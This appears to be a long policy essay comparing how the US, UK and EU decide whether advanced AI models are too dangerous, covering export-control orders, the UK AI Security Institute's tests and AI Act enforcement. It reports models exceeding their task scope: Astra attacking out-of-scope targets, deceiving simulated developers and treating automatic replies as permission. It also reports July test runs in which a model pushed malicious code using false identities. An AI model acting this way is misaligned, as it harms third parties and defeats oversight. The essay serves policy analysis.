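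The harm done by a precautionary stop depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day offline does one unit of harm, that leaving a dangerous bypass open would do 200 units, and that the stop lasts until testers know whether the bypass is dangerous. If the tests take two days, a false alarm does 2 units of harm. Under the rule for deciding under doubt, the stop is then worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds 2/(2 + 200), or about 1 per cent. If the tests take 18 days, the cut-off rises to 18/(18 + 200), or about 8 per cent. A government that can test quickly can therefore act fairly on weaker evidence, which is a good argument for giving CAISI more money.

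On this reasoning, the weekend of 12 June is easier to defend than the two weeks after it. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already reproduced the findings with other companies' models. Government testers would have wanted to check that claim themselves, but running the same requests through a few public models need not take long. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the pace in Fortune (2026), saying that in "just two weeks" the department had worked to protect security and American leadership in AI. Part of that time went into building and testing the new filter, but that work would justify keeping the model offline only if the old filter had been unsafe.

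The government can have good reason to keep its evidence secret. It may know from intelligence sources that a foreign service is trying to use a particular model, and explaining how it knows could lose it those sources. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military use had some basis in the models' reported abilities. But American courts and congressional committees handle classified evidence, and the House members offered to hold a classified meeting. The need to protect a source is a reason to show the evidence to fewer people, but someone outside the department that made the decision could still check it.

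### The case against an unexplained ruling

Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that it rests on a law and a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It objected to the standard applied to Fable 5, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so nobody could release a new model if one such weakness were enough for a recall. Lutnick could have replied that Fable 5 deserved a stricter standard because its underlying model was more capable, but he did not say so in public, so other developers could not tell what standard their own models had to meet.

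The lack of reasons also made it impossible to rule out a bad motive. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Hickok quotes Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, boasting that his department had "kicked" the company out of its building. On the night of the order, Albergotti raised the possibility of political retribution. No public evidence shows that Lutnick acted for that reason, and the request to restrict GPT-5.6 suggests the government was worried about powerful cyber models in general. A written explanation would have let people judge his motive, and it would also have protected him if his reasons were good.

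Hickok's main objection to the standing process is that an intelligence agency should not be the judge. The NSA is a plausible choice because of its deep expertise in computer attacks, but its whole culture depends on secrecy, and Executive Order 14409 does not require it to send Congress even an unclassified summary. She adds that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use. The agency also has an interest in a low threshold, which would give it early access to more models that are good at finding flaws, and it could use those models to break into foreign computers. Nothing suggests that the director has set the threshold with that in mind, but the threshold is secret, so nobody outside the government could tell.

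Much of the harm from an unexplained order falls on customers. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and De Mooy points out that hospitals, banks and universities now know that an important supplier can disappear overnight, with no published process for restoring it. Some of them use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so switching it off harms their security as well as their business.

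The Commerce Department already has a more orderly method. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use a category of the export rules meant for new technologies to publish a temporary control on models that meet stated technical criteria. The control would apply to every developer, and developers would know the limit in advance. Publishing it would take longer than sending a letter, but the department could still send a letter in an emergency and let it expire unless a published rule replaced it.

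### What the Super Intelligence Force may decide

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four heads a body whose main job is testing AI models.

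When the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, it started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Including biology could matter because Executive Order 14409 leaves it out. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

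Clayton's public remarks suggest he will not recommend a strong new regulator. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejects a pause in development and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't make anyone responsible for ruling on test results before a model is released.

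He may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this arrangement from finance, where an industry-funded body writes rules for brokers and disciplines them under the SEC's supervision. An AI version could pay its experts more than CAISI does and treat all its members alike. But unless a government agency had to approve its rules and could overturn individual rulings, as the SEC can, the companies would jointly set their own thresholds, which is close to the option that specialists in the Oxford survey liked least.

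The Force has been firmer about incidents than about thresholds. Its leaders warned developers in October that they would not tolerate late notification, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, is designing the system through which companies will report such events. Reports of real incidents would give the government evidence that does not depend on a test setting, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. The ten practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published in October leave earlier decisions to the developer, whose leadership should be satisfied before risky work starts or resumes.

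By December the Force was concentrating on the companies' own controls. On 3 December its members met the signers of the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, to set dates for some of these controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force could still recommend that the White House publish the testing framework, give CAISSI a formal part in the NSA director's rulings or create a way to appeal. However, its charter directs it towards "existing authorities", which include the export-control powers behind the Fable order. Unless the Force recommends limits on those powers, a Commerce Secretary could again restrict a model by private letter.

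## The UK AI Security Institute: a technical body that tests and does not decide

Britain's arrangement is almost the reverse of the American one. The government's AI Security Institute publishes what it finds about named models, but no British authority can block a release if a model looks too dangerous. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained about this in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Developers deal with the institute voluntarily, and no regulator can insist on testing a model before release.

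Rishi Sunak created the institute in 2023 as prime minister. It is part of the executive branch, so its director, Henry de Zoete, answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. In August, Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, described it as part of the science department, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that this department no longer exists.

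The institute has roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The government had committed £360 million to it by then and promised another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Access by permission

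In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their models before release, but some did not follow through. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that the institute could not get access to some developers' models.

Access has since improved. The institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Trump administration later temporarily stopped foreign bodies from testing such models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that testing had resumed by 12 October, and WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)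 adds that it resumed after work with developers and the US government. The institute therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

Of the five jobs, the institute does only the testing. It does not set thresholds, certify models or rule on whether they are safe enough. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, defended this limit in February 2025 when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be".

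### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert level, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. These exercises test skills separately, but a real attack combines many of them, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

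Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the model would probably have done better with more tokens. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

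The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anyone applying a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened systems, would still have had to judge whether the model met it.

In May UK AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.37. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete this network, and no other model had completed it either. A ruling on a model can go out of date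 if the developer keeps training the model, even if no new product appears.

It is hard to show that the April evaluation changed any decision about Mythos Preview. On 7 April, six days before the institute published its findings, Anthropic announced that it was withholding the model from the public. The company might have received private results earlier, but there is no public evidence that they influenced its decision.

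The institute's work on safeguards affects companies' products more directly. Its staff try to get round a model's refusals, then tell the developer how they did it. Xander Davies, who leads this team, says companies try to fix the problems and report back. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time staff needed to find a universal bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute's advice may have contributed, but companies were also improving safeguards on their own, and the figure does not separate the two effects.

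### Astra goes out of bounds

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested instead whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. It ran the test in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, and these involved deceiving the simulated developers.

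Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after staff rewrote the task to say that only certain local ones were in scope, so unclear instructions do not explain all of this behaviour. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

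OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its own document on the model, that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol. In one of the company's tests, Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results may be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer can train a model not to repeat a known failure without removing the tendency that caused it. The institute says past incidents are a good source of tests, but evaluators also need to find failures nobody has seen before.

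An independent judge would have had to explain how the two results fitted together, but OpenAI did not have to and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It included the institute's findings in the technical document but, as Socket points out, not in the launch announcement. The institute published its own account 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI could fairly answer that its normal safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The institute agreed that they are, but thought isolation and monitoring might also be necessary.

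No public evidence shows that the findings delayed Astra or changed the terms of its release. On the day the institute published them, the press reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar failing, but credited the company's internal tests.

### What ministers did

The institute has had a clearer effect on the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In November it sent him a letter saying that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. On 30 November he quoted the letter to a committee of MPs (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement in 2027.

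He had also seen the results of a new test that the institute published the next day, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The simulated network was hardened this time, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. De Zoete said his staff had expected the test to last much longer. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, told British organisations to reassess their risks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

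Burnham was also concerned about a cyberattack that had just disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions. He said the attackers had used AI. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to change the prime minister's attitude.

None of this was binding on developers. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The test results came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the version customers got had stricter safeguards.

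### The July runs on the live internet

In July 2026, models that the institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Staff were comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. They gave the models internet access, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' cyber filters. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the runs. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, compared with one of Sol's 35.

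In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its acceptance. A volunteer who maintained the project refused to approve it. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on the 28th, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. They stopped the tests within an hour. The runs had no real-time monitor. Some instructions were also faulty and made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond it, although models misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the models what they could and could not do with their internet access. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open access with older models and had not revisited that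 decision quickly enough.

The incident still showed, more convincingly than a closed simulation could have, that models could deceive real people in pursuit of a goal without anyone telling them to. But the institute had failed to contain the models it was testing, even though it advises developers on how to contain theirs.

### Who reviews the reviewer?

The institute disclosed the incident within about nine days, listed its own mistakes and said it would work with METR on an independent review. By late October, the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed a post on security changes and, on 23 October, the institute's own investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, but no METR review. Anthropic also planned to study the records, but it has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than its model, and the institute has the opposite interest.

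METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents at AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The same reasoning applies to a government tester, and outside checks would also improve its ordinary results. In the test published in December, a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The institute reported the error itself, but an outside team might have caught it before the runs.

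Parliament can question the institute but has had trouble arranging a meeting. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the meeting it requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. MPs are also poorly placed to find a faulty router. But they could require an annual outside review of the institute's methods and ensure that it is published.

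### What the lack of power buys

The best argument for the present design is that developers have little to fear from cooperating. They can hand over an unreleased model, switch off its filters and explain how it works, knowing that the testers cannot use what they learn to block the model's release. The institute has published embarrassing findings about Anthropic and OpenAI and has kept working with them. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary access but no longer publishes its assessments, so voluntary access alone does not explain the British institute's openness.

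The drawback is that the institute provides a second assessment, but the company still makes the final judgement. Sunak, who created the institute, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this was a job for democratic institutions. The institute also has to stay on good terms with the companies it criticises. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if it had.

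### Should the institute have legal powers?

In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would define its role (Society for Computers and Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). A planned bill would also have made the companies' promises of pre-release testing legally binding, but it did not appear. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports claims by unnamed Labour sources that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration.

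Members of both houses took up the question again in 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer called for AI principles with legal force and said Parliament had the "legislative capability, knowledge and history" to act. In September, the human rights committee asked for an AI bill and a single regulator. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services. The amendments concerned statutory powers for the institute. Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it is unlikely to pass without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

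Ministers have promised less than voters seem to want. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported polling in which three-quarters of the public backed statutory regulatory powers for the AI Security Institute. The polling does not show how people would weigh those powers against later access to new products.

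"Legal powers" could mean a right to test models or a right to rule on them, and the case for the first is much stronger. A legal right to test would stop a developer from refusing access to the model that most needs examining. It could also guarantee enough time for testing before release and a right to publish the results. But a law can force a company to hand over a model more easily than it can make the company's engineers helpful. The right would also be hard to enforce for a model that the US government forbids an American company to share.

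If the institute could block releases, its findings would have consequences. But companies might then tell its staff only what the law required, and scientists who joined to do research would spend more time defending rulings against lawyers. The institute would also be judging its own tests. If it had held this power in July, it could have ruled on Mythos 5 using behaviour that its own faulty set-up had encouraged. And because the leading developers are American, a British ban would keep a model from British users but not from attackers elsewhere.

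Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes how the Commons business committee proposed in November to divide the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits and could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release.

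This would let the institute remain a scientific body while taking the final ruling away from the company. Developers would probably still be somewhat less candid, since they would know that the regulator could act on the institute's findings. The regulator would also need enough experts to question the institute's evidence, or it would just repeat the institute's conclusions with legal force. The committee says that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what right of challenge exists. After the July runs, that right should cover how the institute conducted a test as well as what the regulator concluded from it.

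## The European Union: experts can raise an alert and the Commission decides

The European Union already has most of the powers that the Commons business committee wants for Britain. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, test it and order it off the European market. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers gave it these powers in the AI Act, which they adopted in 2024. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work, and a panel of 60 outside experts can warn the office about a model but cannot make it act.

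### Which models have "systemic risk"

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply only to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has them.

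Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. They cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. On reach, the law presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law does not specify how much each criterion counts or set an overall threshold for designation, so two officials could apply the criteria to the same model and disagree.

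Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact test, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin during training. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The model stays in the class unless the developer proves its case, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

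A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with detailed new reasons. If the Commission refuses to lift the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again, by which time it may have replaced the model.

A model can be in the class without anyone having found it dangerous, since computation is only a first filter. The high-impact test compares a model with the best ones, so it gets harder to meet as they improve, even though the help a beginner needs stays the same. Still, elected representatives helped to set this threshold, unlike the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic or the NSA. The Commission can revise the 10<sup>25</sup> figure, but the Parliament or the Council can veto the change.

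### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most leading developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document finished in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the law.

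Under the Code, each developer defines its own levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, decides which levels are acceptable and judges its models against them. OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's CB-2 therefore still apply in Europe, but there the developer has to send the Commission its reasoning, and the Commission can disagree and demand more.

The developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the danger concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. The Code allows a developer to go without them in two cases:

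- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Its scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.
- The developer looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

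In either case the developer must justify the omission to the Commission. This is firmer than OpenAI's promise to use outsiders "when available and feasible", because the Code defines the exceptions and someone outside the company can check the justification. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies. The second exception also gives it a reason to offer poor terms, since good evaluators may all refuse the work if they get too little time or access. If outsiders do evaluate the model and find it dangerous, their finding does not bind the developer.

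### How the experts raise an alert

The Commission chooses the scientific panel through a public call. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Where suitable candidates apply, each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area has one to three members, and together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel.

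During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish their interests and any relevant interests of close family. The ban does not cover past jobs, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Extending the ban to past jobs would exclude many of the people who know how developers test their models, so requiring members to publish their interests is a reasonable compromise.

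The panel has much more technical expertise than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and says that most members are academics. Members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the paper on risk thresholds; and two biosecurity specialists, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu.

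Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A majority of all members must vote for the alert, which means 31 votes if the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or take other measures. It can delay the start of that period by asking for more information, and it can close the alert without acting. The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons for refusing a request for information, but not for closing an alert.

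Despite its standing, the panel has limited access to evidence. A third of the members must authorise a request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office can still refuse it. If the documents arrive, only the member leading the task and two colleagues may read them, so up to 57 others would vote on an alert without having seen the main evidence. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would be unpaid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. These rules protect trade secrets and limit costs, but they make an alert most likely when the evidence is already public and the AI Office least needs an alert.

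### Testing, penalties and the courts

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the national governments. The Office may do this to check compliance when a developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the class. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of the panel.

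A second set of rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), specifies the access the Commission can demand, which can include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot learn what the testers asked. The UK AI Security Institute has none of these powers. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to its choice.

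If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the file.

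In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The evidence must appear at first sight to show that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the order against Claude Fable 5, but the Commission would have to identify a breach of a published law, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

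The General Court and, on appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines. They review a designation or a recall more narrowly, looking only at whether the decision was lawful. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually check that the Commission got the facts right, considered the relevant evidence, gave reasons and made no obvious error. They could annul a designation based on a misread test, but they would be unlikely to replace the Commission's view of how much risk is acceptable with their own. A case can easily take more than a year, and the decision stays in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it.

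The courts are also much more likely to correct a false alarm than a missed danger, so they protect developers better than they protect the public. A company can sue over a designation, but a citizen who thinks the Commission wrongly failed to act on a dangerous model would struggle to show the direct and individual concern that EU law requires.

### One model through the whole procedure

Suppose a developer sells Heron, a hypothetical model for biologists, in the EU. Training took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fifth below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and the developer didn't notify the Commission. Outside researchers then publish tests suggesting that Heron helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work as much as far larger models do.

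1. Twenty panel members authorise a request for the developer's own test results. The AI Office takes two weeks to approve the request, and the developer takes three to answer it.
2. Three members read the results and brief the others. A week later 34 of the 60 vote for an alert.
3. The AI Office informs the AI Board and, after two more weeks, decides to take up the case. Eight weeks have passed since the panel's first request.
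4. The Commission designates Heron, relying mainly on its benchmark results in biology. The developer now has to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and it adds a filter that it considers adequate.
5. Two outside experts test Heron for the Commission and get past the filter in an afternoon. The Commission demands a better one. When the developer refuses, the Commission restricts sales to vetted laboratories and starts proceedings for a fine.
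6. The developer asks the General Court to annul the designation and the restriction.

| Job | Who does it in Heron's case |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The Parliament and the Council wrote the systemic-risk test into law, while the developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk |
| Testing the model | The developer, outside researchers and the Commission's experts |
| Making the determination | The Commission |
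| Deciding the consequence | The Act fixes the basic duties, and the Commission decides on anything further |
| Reviewing the decision | The EU courts |

The order of steps 4 and 5 is awkward because, under Article 92, the Commission can investigate systemic risks only in models already in the class. It would therefore have to designate Heron before testing it for those risks. Before designation, it could test Heron only to check compliance with the Act. This problem does not arise for a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because the law places it in the class from the start.

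Heron also stays on sale during the first four steps unless the Commission uses its emergency power. Eight weeks is slow compared with the one night OpenAI took to reach its conclusion about Astra. The same steps would have taken about three weeks if the panel had relied only on the published tests.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI) dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, so it is directly relevant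 to who checks dangerous capabilities.

In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke about the safety requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

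These incidents happened during testing, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

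The wording of the law makes this uncertain. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, that excludes an unreleased model, regardless of what it did to Hugging Face. In the Commission's favour, the duty to notify can begin before a model is finished, so the law clearly provides for some supervision before release. Until a court decides, a developer could refuse to hand over an unreleased model and have a respectable argument for refusing.

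The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November. As of early December, neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced a qualified alert, a designation, a restriction or a fine under these rules. The lack of designations means little, since the computation used to train the most advanced models probably puts them all in the class already. The panel may also have sent an alert privately, because its rules on publication do not mention alerts.

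Requests for information are a normal first step, and four months is a short time for an investigation. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. So far, the Commission has not publicly ruled on any answer to its requests.

### Is the AI Office big enough?

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. That is slightly more than the UK AI Security Institute has, but the British staff concentrate on research and testing, while the AI Office also has to enforce rules on copyright and transparency. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 people were joining the office to monitor companies. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's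 negotiations on the Act, says the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

The panel and the appointed experts can fill some of the gap. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate is also on the panel's list of members, so he may advise the office on a model and vote on whether to send the office an alert about that model. The panel's rules allow the Commission to take a member off a task if evaluation work would compromise their impartiality, but keeping the two roles separate would be simpler.

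The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These facilities are useful only if the Commission can get the models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders, and that an EU official, speaking anonymously, said this could happen again. Like the proposed British right to test, the Commission's right to access would be hard to enforce in that situation, because enforcing it would mean fining an American company for obeying American law.

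### A political body as judge

The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology. This is the most serious objection to making the Commission the judge. It would rule on American models while negotiating trade with the United States and promoting Europe's own AI industry. A commissioner might delay a justified recall to protect a trade deal, while a strict ruling would raise the suspicion that the Commission wanted to help a European competitor such as Mistral.

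After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google in July, under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The Commission had imposed the fine despite American pressure, which is some evidence that it can withstand it. But a fine doesn't stop European hospitals and banks from using Google's search engine, whereas a recall would remove an AI model from their systems.

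There is also a case for involving politicians, because how much risk Europeans should accept in return for a useful product is a political choice. The Commission is accountable for that choice to the European Parliament, which elects the Commission's president after national leaders propose a candidate, and can force all the commissioners to resign. Although independent experts would be harder to pressure, they would also be harder to remove if the public disliked how cautious they were.

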